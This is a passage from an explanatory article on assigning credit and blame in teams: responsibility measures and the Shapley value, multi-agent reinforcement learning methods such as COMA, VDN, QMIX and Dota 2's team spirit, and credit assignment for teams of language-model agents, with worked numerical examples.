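A replay shows no effect if a teammate would have done the same job. In the interrupted spell example, Mary stood ready to act, so the total effect of Alice's interrupt is zero. The decomposition also gives zero for both routes. Only the opposite order shows that, without Alice's interrupt, Mary's response would have saved Bob from losing 40 points.

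Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, handle such cases by asking how close an action came to being decisive. If an action is a cause of the result, its *degree of responsibility* is

1 / (1 + k)

where k is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the result depended on that action. An action that is not a cause gets zero.

In an 11–0 vote, five other supporters would have to switch sides before one voter could change the winner, so each voter has a responsibility of 1/6. In a 6–5 vote, k is zero and each winning voter has a responsibility of 1. Three measures treat the two elections as follows:

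| Measure | Each winning voter, 6–5 | Sum | Each voter, 11–0 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal contribution | 1 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Shapley value | 1/6 | 1 | 1/11 | 1 |
| Degree of responsibility | 1 | 6 | 1/6 | 1.83 |

The responsibility measure gives each voter in the 11–0 vote a nonzero score, whereas marginal contribution gives them all zero. *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* (2016) reports that the responsibility measure also matches, at least qualitatively, how people assign responsibility.

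Unlike the Shapley value, the degree of responsibility can distinguish a player who acted from one who was ready to act. In an example from Chockler and Halpern, Suzy's rock breaks a bottle just before Billy's equally accurate rock would have. Suzy's responsibility is 1/2 and Billy's is zero. Alice and Mary would get the same figures for the interrupted spell. But the result depends on which alternatives the model allows. If it allows a case in which Suzy doesn't throw and Billy's accurate throw somehow misses, Suzy's responsibility rises to 1.

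The measure counts changes regardless of their size. Halpern describes one voter with a single vote and another who controls 1,000. If the larger voter is allowed to split those votes evenly, that one change is enough to make the smaller voter decisive, so the smaller voter scores 1/2.

Chockler and Halpern suggest adding weights, using the example of a porch that can bear 999 pounds. It collapses after one person dumps 900 pounds of rubbish on it and another dumps 100. They put each person's responsibility at 1/2, but by their own definition it should be 1, since the porch would have survived either load alone. Weights leave it at 1, because removing either load prevents the collapse without any other change. Weights do help if either load alone would have broken the porch, in which case the responsibilities become 0.9 for the heavier load and 0.1 for the lighter.

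A player can also reduce their own responsibility by having a backup plan. In the 2022 paper, an assassin poisons a victim's water and would have done so later if they had missed the first chance. The assassin's responsibility is 1/2, but it would be 1 without the backup plan. Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic correct this by not counting changes to the same agent's backup actions. Likewise, a healer who would have healed Bob a moment later should not lose credit for healing him now.

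Responsibility in this sense ignores what people knew, so Chockler and Halpern define *blame* as the average responsibility a person should have expected before acting. Suppose ten marksmen fire and only one has a live bullet, but none of them knows who. The one with the live bullet has a responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but each has a blame of 1/10.

### Should responsibility add up?

The definition of responsibility does not require the figures to sum to 1, because several people can each be decisive for the same result. Chockler and Halpern note that American law sometimes similarly holds that one wrongdoer's responsibility does not shrink because another also caused the damage. Total payments are still limited to the loss, so the owner of a broken $100 bottle can recover only $100.

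A measure whose shares must add up to the total is also more sensitive to the size of the group. Chockler and Halpern point out that a winning voter has a responsibility of 1 in both a 1–0 and a 100–99 election, although the voter in the larger election might reasonably say "I wasn't the only one." The Shapley value gives these voters 1 and 1/100, respectively. *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings* (Friedenberg and Halpern, 2019) accordingly first defines blame for a group, then uses the Shapley value to divide it among the members.

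This is a problem when the measure is supposed to encourage good decisions. Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2021), in *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, measure blame by how far a team falls short of its best possible result. They prove that no method can satisfy the adding-up, symmetry and dummy axioms and also guarantee that an agent's blame never rises when it makes a change that improves the team's result while the others act as before. Their compromise, *average participation*, distributes less than the full shortfall and satisfies a weaker version of that guarantee.

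A small game shows the conflict. Bob and Mary each go left or right, and the team's result is:

| | Mary goes left | Mary goes right |
|---|---|---|
| Bob goes left | 60 | 50 |
| Bob goes right | 0 | 100 |

Suppose the best possible team result is 100, and Bob goes left. If Mary goes right, the team gets 50. Mary alone could have improved this by 10, and Bob alone by 50, so the Shapley value assigns 5 points of blame to Mary and 45 to Bob. If Mary goes left instead, the team gets 60. Neither player could improve this result alone, so the Shapley value splits the shortfall of 40 equally between them. Mary's blame therefore rises from 5 to 20, even though she made the better choice given what Bob did. Blame based on marginal contribution rewards her choice, falling from 10 to zero when she goes left, but it then assigns neither player any blame for the 40-point shortfall.

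## How do learning agents get individual credit from a shared reward?

In *reinforcement learning*, a program called an agent tries actions, receives a number called a reward, and becomes more likely to repeat the actions that earned more than usual. Agents in a team often receive a *shared reward*, the same number for every member, such as the total damage the group dealt. Because agents learn from their rewards, any flaw in how a reward assigns credit changes their behaviour. For example, the Shapley value can raise Mary's blame when she makes the better choice, so an agent trained to reduce that blame would learn to make the worse one.

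### Why a shared reward teaches slowly

A shared reward is correct on average. If Mary's help adds 1 point to the team's result, her reward is on average 1 point higher when she helps. But her reward also includes everything her teammates did, and their results vary. Suppose each teammate's contribution has a standard deviation of 5 points. To detect Mary's 1 point, the learner has to try helping and not helping many times and compare the averages:

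| Teammates | Standard deviation of the shared reward | Trials of each option for a typical error of half a point |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 200 |
| 4 | 10 | 800 |
| 100 | 50 | 20,000 |

The number of trials needed to learn from a shared reward grows in proportion to the number of teammates. *Explicit Credit Assignment through Local Rewards and Dependence Graphs* (Le and Ta, 2026) cites theoretical work showing that any algorithm that learns this way can need more data as the team grows.

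A shared reward also goes to idle agents. If Bob kills the monster while Mary stands still, she gets the full reward. With enough trials, the averages would show that helping is better, but until then Bob's successes reinforce her idleness. Once Bob is skilled, Mary's early attempts to help may get in his way and lower the team's result, which teaches her to stop trying before she is good enough to be useful.

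An alternative is to reward each agent for its own recorded output, which Le and Ta call a *local reward*. This removes most of the noise, but Mary would get no reward for strengthening Bob.

### Difference rewards

David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer developed an early solution, which they applied to the routing of data through networks in *Collective Intelligence, Data Routing and Braess' Paradox* (2002). A *difference reward* subtracts what the team would have earned if the agent had taken some default action:

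Dᵢ = G(a) − G(a with agent i's action replaced by the default)

Here, a is the list of everyone's actions and G is the team's reward. If the default action is to do nothing, Dᵢ is the agent's marginal contribution. Wolpert and Tumer called this version the *wonderful life utility*, because it compares the world with one in which the agent "had never existed".

This score has the property that made marginal contribution a good reward for the program playing Mary's part. As long as her teammates act as before, any change in her score equals the change in the team's result. This holds for any default because the subtracted term never depends on her own action. The choice of default therefore can't change which action is best for her, but it does change how noisy her score is. If the agents' contributions add up, her teammates' contributions appear in both terms and cancel, so she learns as quickly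 with 100 teammates as with one. If they multiply, some noise remains. Suppose Bob's blow varies between 50 and 150 points and Mary gives it a 10% bonus. The shared reward varies between 55 and 165, while her difference reward varies only between 5 and 15, and is always zero if she stands still.

The main difficulty is calculating G for a situation that did not occur, which requires a formula or a simulator. An action's effects over time also complicate the calculation. Wolpert and Tumer's version sets everything the agent's action affected to zero instead of working out how teammates would have responded.

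### COMA

Wolpert and Tumer also proposed comparing an agent's action with its own average alternative, a score they called the *aristocrat utility*. COMA (counterfactual multi-agent policy gradients), which Jakob Foerster and colleagues published in 2018, uses the same comparison:

Aᵢ = Q(a) − Σ πᵢ(b) × Q(a with agent i's action replaced by b)

Q is the team's expected total reward from now on, and πᵢ(b) is the probability that agent i chooses action b. COMA trains a neural network, called a critic, to estimate Q, so it does not need a simulator.

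Suppose Mary gives her bonus 60% of the time, which leads to 121 points, and attacks 40% of the time, which leads to 125. Her average is 0.6 × 121 + 0.4 × 125 = 122.6. Measured against that average, giving the bonus gets a credit of −1.6 and attacking gets +2.4, so she learns to attack more often. An agent that always stands still gets zero credit, because the points from its only action equal its average.

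An agent's credit is only as accurate as the critic used to calculate it. Deshmukh, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) point out in *COSAC* that the critic has to represent a number of joint actions that grows exponentially with team size. Ten agents with five actions each have 5¹⁰, or about 9.8 million, joint actions in every situation.

### VDN and QMIX

VDN (value-decomposition networks), which Peter Sunehag and colleagues introduced in 2017, avoids this growth by giving each agent its own value function and adding them:

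Q_total = Q₁ + Q₂ + … + Qₙ

Training adjusts the individual values until their sum predicts the shared reward. This fitting divides the credit among the agents, much as adjusted plus-minus divides a basketball team's margin among its players. The ten agents now need only 50 values in each situation instead of 9.8 million. After training, they can also act without communicating, because the sum is highest when each agent picks its own highest-valued action.

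QMIX, published by Tabish Rashid and colleagues in 2018, keeps this advantage but allows more ways of combining the values. It requires only that the total never fall when an individual value rises:

∂Q_total / ∂Qᵢ ≥ 0

A monotonic combination can represent bonuses that multiply. Suppose Bob always attacks and his two allies each help half the time. The result is 100 when neither ally helps, 110 when either one helps alone, and 121 when both help. The best additive fit gives 120.75 when both help, while a monotonic combination can match all four results.

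Wang, Ren and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Understanding Cooperative Multi-Agent Q-Learning with Value Factorization*, worked out what credit the additive fit assigns. If the agents in the training data choose their actions independently, then, apart from constants that cancel in the sum:

Qᵢ(aᵢ) = average team result when agent i chooses aᵢ − (n − 1)/n × overall average team result

VDN therefore compares each action with an average, as COMA does, although this comparison is not explicitly programmed. The factor (n − 1)/n makes the individual values add up to the team's average. If three agents together earn 9 points whatever they do, VDN assigns 3 to each, whereas COMA assigns zero.

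### A game that the additive fit gets wrong

Son, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *QTRAN*, use a small game to show the limits of both methods. Two agents each choose A, B or C, and the team gets:

| | Second agent: A | Second agent: B | Second agent: C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First agent: A** | 8 | −12 | −12 |
| **First agent: B** | −12 | 0 | 0 |
| **First agent: C** | −12 | 0 | 0 |

The best result is 8, when both choose A. Suppose that during training both choose at random. The formula for the additive fit gives:

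- An agent that chooses A gets (8 − 12 − 12) / 3 = −5.33 on average.
- An agent that chooses B or C gets (−12 + 0 + 0) / 3 = −4.
- The overall average is −40/9 = −4.44, and half of it is −2.22.
- The value of A is therefore −5.33 + 2.22 = −3.11, and the value of B or C is −4 + 2.22 = −1.78.

| Joint choice | True result | Additive fit |
|---|---|---|
| Both choose A | 8 | −6.22 |
| Exactly one chooses A | −12 | −4.89 |
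| Neither chooses A | 0 | −3.56 |

The fit gives the best joint choice the lowest value, so each agent picks B or C and the team gets 0. When Son and colleagues trained VDN on 20,000 random plays, its estimates were less exact (−5.42 for both choosing A), but the agents still avoided A, with one settling on C and the other on B.

This happens because the effect of each agent's choice depends on what the other chooses. If both agents are choosing B and one switches to A, the team loses 12 points. If both switch, the team gains 8 points, whereas it would lose 24 if the effects of the two switches added up. This 32-point difference arises only when both choose A, and VDN has no term for it because it gives each agent's A a single value, whatever the other agent chooses.

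The failure also depends on how often the agents try A. If an agent's partner chooses A with probability p, the agent's average reward is 20p − 12 for choosing A and −12p for choosing B. A is better only when p is above 37.5%, but random play gives 33.3%. Slightly more practice with A would therefore lead the additive fit to the right answer. Wang and colleagues similarly prove that when the training data come mostly from the agents' current best actions, the additive fit has a stable solution that produces optimal play. With uniformly random data, its estimates can grow without limit in some games.

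Better credit for individual actions does not solve the problem. With a random partner, B still scores 1.33 points more than A on average under difference rewards and COMA. Once both agents choose B, an agent that switches to A on its own lowers its score by 12 points. Wolpert and Tumer's guarantee applies only to changes by one agent at a time.

QMIX also failed when Son and colleagues trained it on this game. It valued joint choices that included A at about −8 and the others at about 0. In a monotonic combination, A must be at least as good as B whatever the partner does, or at most as good whatever the partner does, but in this game whether A is better than B depends on the partner. This constraint only partly explains the failure, because another monotonic fit would lead the agents to the best result. That fit gives a value of 8 when both agents choose A and −6 otherwise. Its squared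 errors over the nine cells sum to 288, compared with 320 for a fit with −8 and 0. Training therefore settled on the worse of the two fits, perhaps because A does worse on average at the start.

### QTRAN and QPLEX

QTRAN, Son and colleagues' own method, learns a separate, unrestricted estimate of the joint value. It still adds up individual values, but the sum has to match the joint value only at the agents' preferred joint action. Everywhere else, the sum may be too high but not too low. In the matrix game, the trained sum was 8.00 when both agents chose A, which is correct, but 6.13 for A and B, where the true result is −12. This error doesn't change which actions the agents choose, because 8.00 is still the highest sum, but it means that QTRAN's individual values can't measure contribution.

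Son and colleagues also tested the methods in a hunting game, where the team earns 1 point if at least two predators catch a prey together and loses points if one catches it alone. With four predators and the larger penalties, VDN and QMIX agents learned to run away from the prey. The basic version of QTRAN also failed to reach a positive score under the largest penalty, but a variant with a stricter condition on the other joint actions kept improving.

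*An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that more recent methods often outperform QTRAN. One of them, QPLEX, builds the agreement between individual and joint choices into the structure of its network. Wang and colleagues compared QPLEX, QTRAN and VDN on nine battles in the strategy game *StarCraft II*, training each method on fixed recordings of earlier play. QPLEX and QTRAN did well, but VDN did poorly. The recordings came from VDN agents that had learned while playing, so the comparison tests how well each method learns from other agents' data, not whether VDN can learn these battles at all.

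### The Shapley Q-value

Value-decomposition methods divide credit in a way that depends on the form of the combining function, which *Shapley Counterfactual Credits for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021) emphasises as a weakness. The *Shapley Q-value* instead uses the Shapley formula, with the team's expected future reward Q in place of the value function v. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Implicit Credit Assignment for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, write that the algorithm SQDDPG approximates what an agent adds as the group forms one member at a time.

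In the matrix game, if an absent agent counts as choosing B and both agents choose A, the first to join adds −12 and the second adds 20. Averaged over the two joining orders, each agent gets a credit of 4, and the credits sum to the team's 8 points. Difference rewards with the same default would give each agent 20.

But unlike difference rewards, the Shapley Q-value can penalise an agent for a choice that improves the team's result, as Shapley blame can. The critic must also estimate the value of groups with missing members, and those groups may never have played.

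### Team spirit in Dota 2

OpenAI used a much simpler method for OpenAI Five, a team of five agents that played *Dota 2*, a game in which two teams of five heroes try to destroy each other's base. Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019), in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describe how it mixed individual and team rewards through a setting called *team spirit*, written τ:

rᵢ = (1 − τ) × ρᵢ + τ × ρ̄

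Here ρᵢ is what hero i earned, for example by collecting gold or staying healthy, and ρ̄ is the average over the five heroes. If one hero earns 10 points and the others earn nothing, the rewards are:

| Team spirit | Hero who earned the points | Each teammate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 7.6 | 0.6 |
| 0.8 | 3.6 | 1.6 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 |

The total is always 10, so team spirit has the adding-up property, but it doesn't measure who helped. If Mary heals Bob, the points for his improved health count as his. At a team spirit of 0.3, she gets 6% of them, the same as each of the three teammates who did nothing.

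Each hero's reward falls by the average of the opponents' rewards, which gives agents a reason to prevent opponents' output. A unit of gold is worth 0.006 points, so if Mary stops an opponent from collecting 100 gold, the opponents' average is 0.12 lower and each of the five heroes on her team gains 0.12. Mary gets the same credit for this as her teammates at every level of team spirit.

OpenAI (2018) announced that team spirit rose from 0 to 1 during training. The later paper gives a range of 0.3 to 1.0 for the run that beat the world champions, Team OG, in April 2019. In Rerun, a second run with a simpler schedule, team spirit began at 0.3 and started rising towards 0.8 on the thirteenth day. The researchers had planned to raise it to 1.0, but Rerun matched OpenAI Five's skill before they did so.

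Berner and colleagues also compared several fixed team spirit settings early in training. A setting of 0 was best at the very beginning, but 0.3 and 0.5 soon overtook it, and agents trained at 0.5 reached a medium level of skill fastest. This fits their explanation that individual rewards are less noisy while heroes learn basic fighting, and that shared rewards matter more when heroes learn to cooperate. They expected 1.0 to be best later, but the comparison did not run long enough to test this.

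### Following influence through a graph

Team spirit gives every teammate the same share, including teammates an action could not have affected. Le and Ta's method decides whose rewards should count towards an action by using a *dependence graph*, which records which agents can influence one another at each moment.

Suppose Mary acts at step 0 while standing next to Bob. At step 1 Bob is next to Alice, and Dan is always far away from all of them. Mary's action can affect Bob from step 1 and, through him, Alice from step 2. Mary therefore gets credit for her own rewards from step 0, Bob's from step 1, Alice's from step 2 and none of Dan's. If Tⱼᵢ is the number of steps before agent j's action can reach agent i, the credit for the action is:

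Σ over agents i, Σ over steps k ≥ Tⱼᵢ of γᵏ × (agent i's reward at step k)

The discount factor γ, a number below 1, reduces the weight of later rewards. Leaving out rewards that Mary could not have affected removes noise without changing her average learning signal. The credits do not add up to the team's total, because Mary and Bob can both get credit for one of Alice's rewards, but this does not harm training.

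The saving depends on how much the agents interact. With ten agents that never affect one another, Le and Ta's upper bound on the amount of data needed falls by a factor of about ten. The bound does not fall if every agent always affects every other.

When nobody knows the graph, the method learns one by working backwards from outcomes to actions. If seeing what happened to Bob makes it easier to guess what Mary did, then Mary probably affected him. The method links Mary to Bob when this information reduces the uncertainty about her action by more than 10%.

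Le and Ta tested learned graphs on six versions of Level-Based Foraging, a game in which agents must often collect food together. They used two standard learning algorithms: IPPO, in which each agent learns separately, and MAPPO, in which a critic with information about the whole team guides the training. The average scores, leaving out the highest and lowest quarter of runs, were:

| Algorithm | Local rewards | Shared reward | Learned graph |
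|---|---|---|---|
| IPPO | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.89 |
| MAPPO | 0.58 | 0.77 | 0.85 |

A hand-made graph that linked agents within two squares of each other did about as well as the learned one, which suggests that the method found the relevant links, though nearness is a simple pattern to learn. The method assumes that an agent can tell from its own situation which others might affect it, and it accounts only for the influence of other agents' actions, not their positions or condition. It also requires a separate reward for each agent, which many team tasks do not provide.

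### Reward programs written by language models

Designers often add small rewards for useful steps when the final goal is hard to reach by chance, and they have to decide which agent gets each reward. *Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design* (Urgun and Gungor, 2026) tested how much this decision matters in *Overcooked*, a cooking game for two agents. In one kitchen, a counter separates the chefs, so the one who can reach the ingredients must pass them across to the other, who cooks. The team earns 20 points for each three-onion soup it delivers.

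The game's standard extra rewards include 3 points for putting an ingredient in the pot and 5 for picking up a cooked soup, and the chef who performs the action gets all of them. After training with these rewards, the team scored an average of 0.4 points per game, compared with 65.6 when the two chefs split the same rewards equally. The team's total reward for each event was the same in both cases, so only how it was divided can explain the difference. When the acting chef got the full reward, the supplier got nothing for passing ingredients and never learned to do it reliably.

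Another flaw in the standard rewards was that they also gave 5 points for soups nobody had ordered. In 150 test games, the agents delivered 407 soups, all of them worthless, and 386 contained only one onion.

Urgun and Gungor had a language model, GPT-6.1 Sol, repair such rewards:

1. The language model writes the reward as a short program that can pay each agent a different amount.
2. A fixed diagnostic replays recorded moments twice, once with a chef acting and once with the chef standing still, and compares the rewards. This reveals, for example, that picking up a worthless soup pays 5 points.
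3. The language model revises the program, and new agents train on it.
4. The program whose agents earn the most points in the actual task becomes the starting point for the next round.

When the language model only penalised worthless soups, the agents delivered nothing. The return rose to 110.7 in a development run when the model also gave the supplier a share of the reward for useful ingredients. In the final program, each ingredient earned the cook 4.5 points and the supplier 1.5, the same split as a team spirit of 0.5. When Urgun and Gungor gave all 6 points to the cook instead, the return fell by 67.7 points, to 0.4.

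This result seems to conflict with the one from Dota 2, where a team spirit of 0 was better early on. The results probably differ because a Dota hero can collect gold and practise fighting alone, whereas the supplier in the divided kitchen can achieve nothing without the cook.

The evidence that the repair method designs better rewards is weaker than the evidence that the division matters. With newly trained agents, the final program earned 87.2 points, compared with 65.6 for the human-designed equal split. The 95% interval for the difference runs from −8.8 to 50.3, so the difference may be due to chance. A language model with the same tools but no diagnostic reached 37.3. In a second kitchen, where each chef had every ingredient within reach, the model without the diagnostic did almost as well as the model with it, at 372.1 against 380.4. Urgun and Gungor ran each search only once, so some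 of these differences may reflect luck.

### Where a shared reward is enough

Shared rewards remain competitive in small teams. Le and Ta found that they worked well in a movement game with few agents but fell behind as the team grew. In SMAClite, a simplified version of the *StarCraft* battles, learned graphs did not improve on the ordinary rewards.

Learning also depends on how often the team succeeds by chance. In Urgun and Gungor's version of the foraging game, two agents had to collect three pieces of food together. Agents trained only on the shared task reward scored 0.704, slightly more than the 0.664 scored by agents that also received a hand-designed reward for approaching food. The repaired program scored 0.882. In both kitchens, agents trained only on the shared task reward scored zero, because a delivery requires a long series of correct steps and the agents never learned from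 a delivery. Dividing the reward more accurately would not have fixed this, because the problem was that rewards were too rare.

With enough computation, agents can learn even from very rare rewards. In a small-scale test, Berner and colleagues removed all of OpenAI Five's rewards except the one for winning, which every hero receives equally. The agents learned much more slowly but still came to beat a hand-written opponent consistently.

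Much more accurate credit can also improve learning only modestly. Deshmukh and colleagues study teams whose agents act in a fixed order, as teams of language models often do. Their method, COSAC, fits an additive model of the team's reward and includes each agent's effect on those that act later. In simulated tasks with 16 agents, the mean squared error of its credit was 30 times lower than with a shared reward. With ten agents, the points lost during learning fell by only 18%.

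## How is credit assigned in teams of language-model agents?

In a team of language-model agents, each agent is a language model with its own instructions. It reads the task and its teammates' messages, then writes a message that others may read. Often the only feedback is a single score at the end, such as 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. For example, Mary reads a maths problem and writes a plan, and Bob reads both and writes the solution. Only Bob's answer is scored, so Mary's entire contribution is enabled output, meaning her effect on his answer.

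If a record contains everything a team of language-model agents read, an analyst can go back to any point in it, replace one message and let the agents continue from there. The analyst can then observe what happens under the alternative, whereas in basketball, analysts have to estimate how a game would have gone without a particular pass because they can't replay it from that moment.

### Trying other messages

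Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Trace Is the State*, use this possibility in a method called C3 (credit assignment by counterfactual continuation). To credit Mary's plan, it works as follows:

1. Go back to the moment before Mary wrote, and have her write several alternative plans.
2. Let Bob continue from each plan several times, and average the scores.
3. Credit each plan with its own average minus the average of the other plans.

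Suppose Mary writes four plans and Bob tries each one four times:

| Plan | Bob's correct answers | Average score | Average of the other plans | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 of 4 | 1.00 | 0.33 | +0.67 |
| B | 3 of 4 | 0.75 | 0.42 | +0.33 |
| C | 1 of 4 | 0.25 | 0.58 | −0.33 |
| D | 0 of 4 | 0.00 | 0.67 | −0.67 |

Training then makes Mary more likely to write plans like A. COMA compares an action with every alternative, but a message has too many possible wordings to list, so C3 samples a few and runs them. It compares each plan only with the other three, so a good plan's score doesn't raise the baseline it is measured against. If the comparison included all four plans, every credit in the table would be a quarter smaller.

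C3 lets random outcomes vary after the replaced message, whereas the replays in the hospital simulation kept the original random numbers. C3 therefore measures a plan's average value, not whether a different plan would have changed a particular run. The average is more useful for training because Mary will never face exactly the same random events again.

### What the record must contain

C3's credits are unbiased, meaning their errors average to zero over many repetitions, if going back to a point in the record restores everything that affects what happens next. The analyst must also decide in advance how many times to run each plan. Stopping as soon as a plan succeeds, for example, would make its average too high.

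Anything that affects later steps must either be in the record, like the result of a web search, or be random in a way the analyst can reproduce by drawing again. Anything else that affects later steps is *hidden state*, and the guarantee doesn't hold when it is present. Suppose Bob deleted a file during the original run. Restoring the text does not bring the file back, so a new plan that needs the file will fail even if it would have worked originally.

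Chen and colleagues' experiments have no hidden state, because each agent reads only the problem, earlier messages and fixed instructions. Agents that edit files, call outside services or keep a private memory need a much fuller record. Chen and colleagues advise assuming that a system has hidden state unless its builders can show otherwise.

### Deleting an agent

Some methods delete Mary's message instead of replacing it. Suppose Bob gets 40% of answers right without a plan. Subtracting 0.40 from each plan's average gives credits of 0.60, 0.35, −0.15 and −0.40. The plans stay in the same order, but each credit is 0.10 higher than it would be after subtracting 0.50, the average over Mary's four plans. This difference is the value of having Mary write any plan at all, so deletion measures the value of her presence, while C3 measures the value of her choice of action.

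Deletion also changes what later agents read. Bob normally sees a plan, so removing it puts him in a situation that never occurs in the team's ordinary runs. Chen and colleagues prove that more runs cannot remove the resulting offset, because extra runs only give a more precise estimate of the wrong quantity. They call the offset a bias, which is fair if the goal is to judge the message. But a developer deciding whether the team needs Mary at all would want the estimate to include it.

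Like the default action in difference rewards, the offset doesn't change which of Mary's plans is best, so it should matter little when training her. It matters more when an analyst compares Mary's credit with Bob's, because their offsets may differ.

Chen and colleagues measured the offset by deleting the first message of a three-agent team on 150 maths problems. On 52 of them, the message had an above-average influence on the final answer and the alternative messages differed in value. The offset on these 52 problems averaged +0.02, but its absolute value averaged 0.20. Part of that 0.20 must be sampling noise, because each estimate comes from a small number of runs.

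### How noisy the credits are

Chen and colleagues call C3's credit exact, but a credit without systematic error can still be far from the truth. If B runs are divided equally among n alternatives, the variance of a credit due to chance is:

σ² × n² / (B × (n − 1))

Here σ² is the variance of the score once the message is fixed. If the result after each plan is as uncertain as a coin toss, σ² is 0.25. Sixteen runs over four plans then give a typical error of about 0.29, nearly as large as plan B's credit of 0.33.

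The number of agents does not appear in the formula. However, the differences that the credits are supposed to detect were much smaller in longer teams. Chen and colleagues measured reliability by calculating the credits for a team's first message twice, from separate halves of the runs, and correlating the two rankings:

| Team | Variance between the messages' true values | Noise variance of a four-run average | Reliability |
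|---|---|---|---|
| 2 agents | 0.077 | 0.023 | 0.64 |
| 3 agents | 0.014 | 0.038 | 0.16 |
| 5 agents | 0.011 | 0.041 | 0.15 |
| 10 agents | 0.003 | 0.049 | 0.01 |

With ten agents, the ranking of first messages was almost entirely due to chance. Each half used two runs per message, and by Chen and colleagues' formula, the ten-agent team would need about a hundred runs per message for its ranking to be as reliable as the two-agent team's. The first of the ten agents only restates the problem, so its wording may matter very little. If so, the low reliability doesn't mean the method missed an important contribution.

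Predicting the credits would take less computation than running the alternatives. Chen and colleagues trained a critic on 400 maths problems to estimate a plan's value from its text, and tested it on 100 others. As a reference, they ran each plan another 16 times. C3 used four runs per plan, and its rankings had an average correlation of 0.69 with the reference, compared with 0.29 for the critic. Two separate references had a correlation of only 0.73 with each other, so C3 was close to the best possible result. Giving the critic up to four times as much training data did not close the gap. But the critic was a small model with no results from the test problems, while C3 had 16 for each. Avoiding new runs made the rankings less accurate, though a larger critic might reduce the loss.

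### Training with C3

Chen and colleagues then trained a two-agent team built from Qwen3-4B, a small open model with about four billion parameters. They mainly compared C3 with MAGRPO, which gives every message in a run the same credit, based on how the run's score compares with those of other runs on the same problem. Each method could use eight scored solutions per problem. For C3, the planner wrote two plans and the solver wrote four solutions for each, so the eight scores could be used to compare both the plans and the solutions. This takes 10 messages, compared with 16 for eight separate runs.

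On MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, the team scored 82.8% after training with C3 and 74.5% after training with MAGRPO. The difference of 8.28 points has a 95% interval of 7.48 to 9.08. On three other sets of problems, the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

The 8.28-point gain depends heavily on a limit of 512 tokens (short pieces of text) per message. With a limit of 2,048 tokens, the team scored 88.5% before any training. C3 raised this to 89.5%, while MAGRPO reached 89.0% before its training broke down. Much of the gain therefore probably came from learning to write short solutions. At the longer limit, C3 used 37% fewer training tokens than MAPPO, which relies on a critic.

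Real teams can be much larger. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (Zhang, 2026) cites a company's report of teams with up to 300 sub-agents. If 300 sub-agents each wrote one message in turn, testing four alternatives four times at every step would take 4,800 continuations to assign credit for a single task. A continuation repeats half the run on average, so this would generate about as much text as 2,400 complete runs. C3 is the only one of the 84 works in Zhang's survey, which goes up to May 2026, that explicitly estimates what would have happened with a different message.

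### Reusing finished runs

COSAC, the method of Deshmukh and colleagues, needs no new scores. This is useful when a score requires a slow test or an expensive judge. The method works on a batch of finished runs:

1. Sort each agent's messages into a few types, for example by which answer they support.
2. Use ridge regression to predict the team's score as a sum of values, one for each agent's type of message.
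3. Let later agents write new replies to an earlier message, without scoring them, to see how the message changes what they write.
4. Credit the message with its own value and with the change in its readers' values, both compared with the agent's average message.

Suppose the regression estimates that a detailed plan from Mary is worth 0.1 more than a short one, and that a solution is worth 0.4 more when Bob checks his work than when he doesn't. Mary writes a detailed plan half the time. Bob checks his work 80% of the time after a detailed plan and 30% after a short one, or 55% overall. A detailed plan gets a direct credit of 0.1 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.05 and an indirect credit of 0.4 × (0.80 − 0.55) = 0.10, so two thirds of its credit comes from its effect on Bob.

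The sum in step 2 is wrong when the value of one message depends on another. Deshmukh and colleagues tested this with a game in which two agents each choose one of four numbers. The team gains a point if both numbers are even or both are odd and loses one otherwise, so no number is good by itself. COSAC learned more slowly than MAGRPO, with an average shortfall of 0.144 compared with 0.104. Adding a term for every pair of choices reduced the shortfall to 0.084. That takes only 16 terms in this game, but larger teams would need many more.

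Deshmukh and colleagues also compared COSAC with C3 in simulated teams, allowing both the same number of scores. With ten agents, the average shortfall was 0.102 for COSAC, 0.125 for MAGRPO and 0.273 for C3. This seems to conflict with C3's success on MATH500. One likely reason is that Deshmukh and colleagues' version of C3 needs extra scores for each agent separately, whereas Chen and colleagues reused the same eight scores for both agents.

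The evidence from language models is limited. Deshmukh and colleagues compared two training methods, COSAC and MAGRPO, on ten programming tasks, using a team of small 1.7-billion-parameter models that acted as planner, programmer, reviewer and finisher. COSAC reduced the shortfall during training by 61% compared with MAGRPO, but one task accounted for 81% of the improvement. On the other nine tasks the reduction was 24%, and COSAC did worse than MAGRPO on four. In most cases both methods ended with the same score, so the benefit was mainly faster learning.

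### Shapley credit in name only

*Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) presents SHARP, a method for teams in which a planner divides a question among workers that use tools such as web search. Each agent's reward combines three things:

- whether the team's final answer is right, which is the same for everyone
- the agent's own credit
- the share of the agent's tool calls that were valid

The paper introduces an agent's credit with the Shapley formula but replaces it with a simpler calculation, because evaluating every group would take too much computation. A worker's credit is the team's score minus the score after removing that worker from the record. This is a marginal contribution rather than a Shapley value, so two workers who find the same essential fact both get zero. The planner gets the average of its workers' credits, with negative credits counted as zero.

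The paper reports average relative gains of 23.66% over the average of several single-agent methods and 14.05% over the average of several multi-agent methods. SHARP scored 32.56 on average across four sets of questions, 1.75 points (about 6%) more than the best competing method, which gives all agents the same team reward and scored 30.81. Some of this gain may come from the reward for valid tool calls rather than from the division of credit.

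### Dividing a list of findings

*Recursive Collective Intelligence* (He, Cai and colleagues, 2026) studies a task in which true Shapley values take little computation. Agents search software documentation for pairs of passages that contradict each other, and the team submits the combined list. The value v(S) of a group S is the score of the list its members would submit together. A program can calculate this score for every group from the claims the agents have already made, without running them again.

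In an example from He and colleagues, there are four true contradictions to find. Each one on the list adds 0.25 to the score, and each false claim subtracts 0.0625. With the agents named Alice, Bob and Mary, three ways of paying them give:

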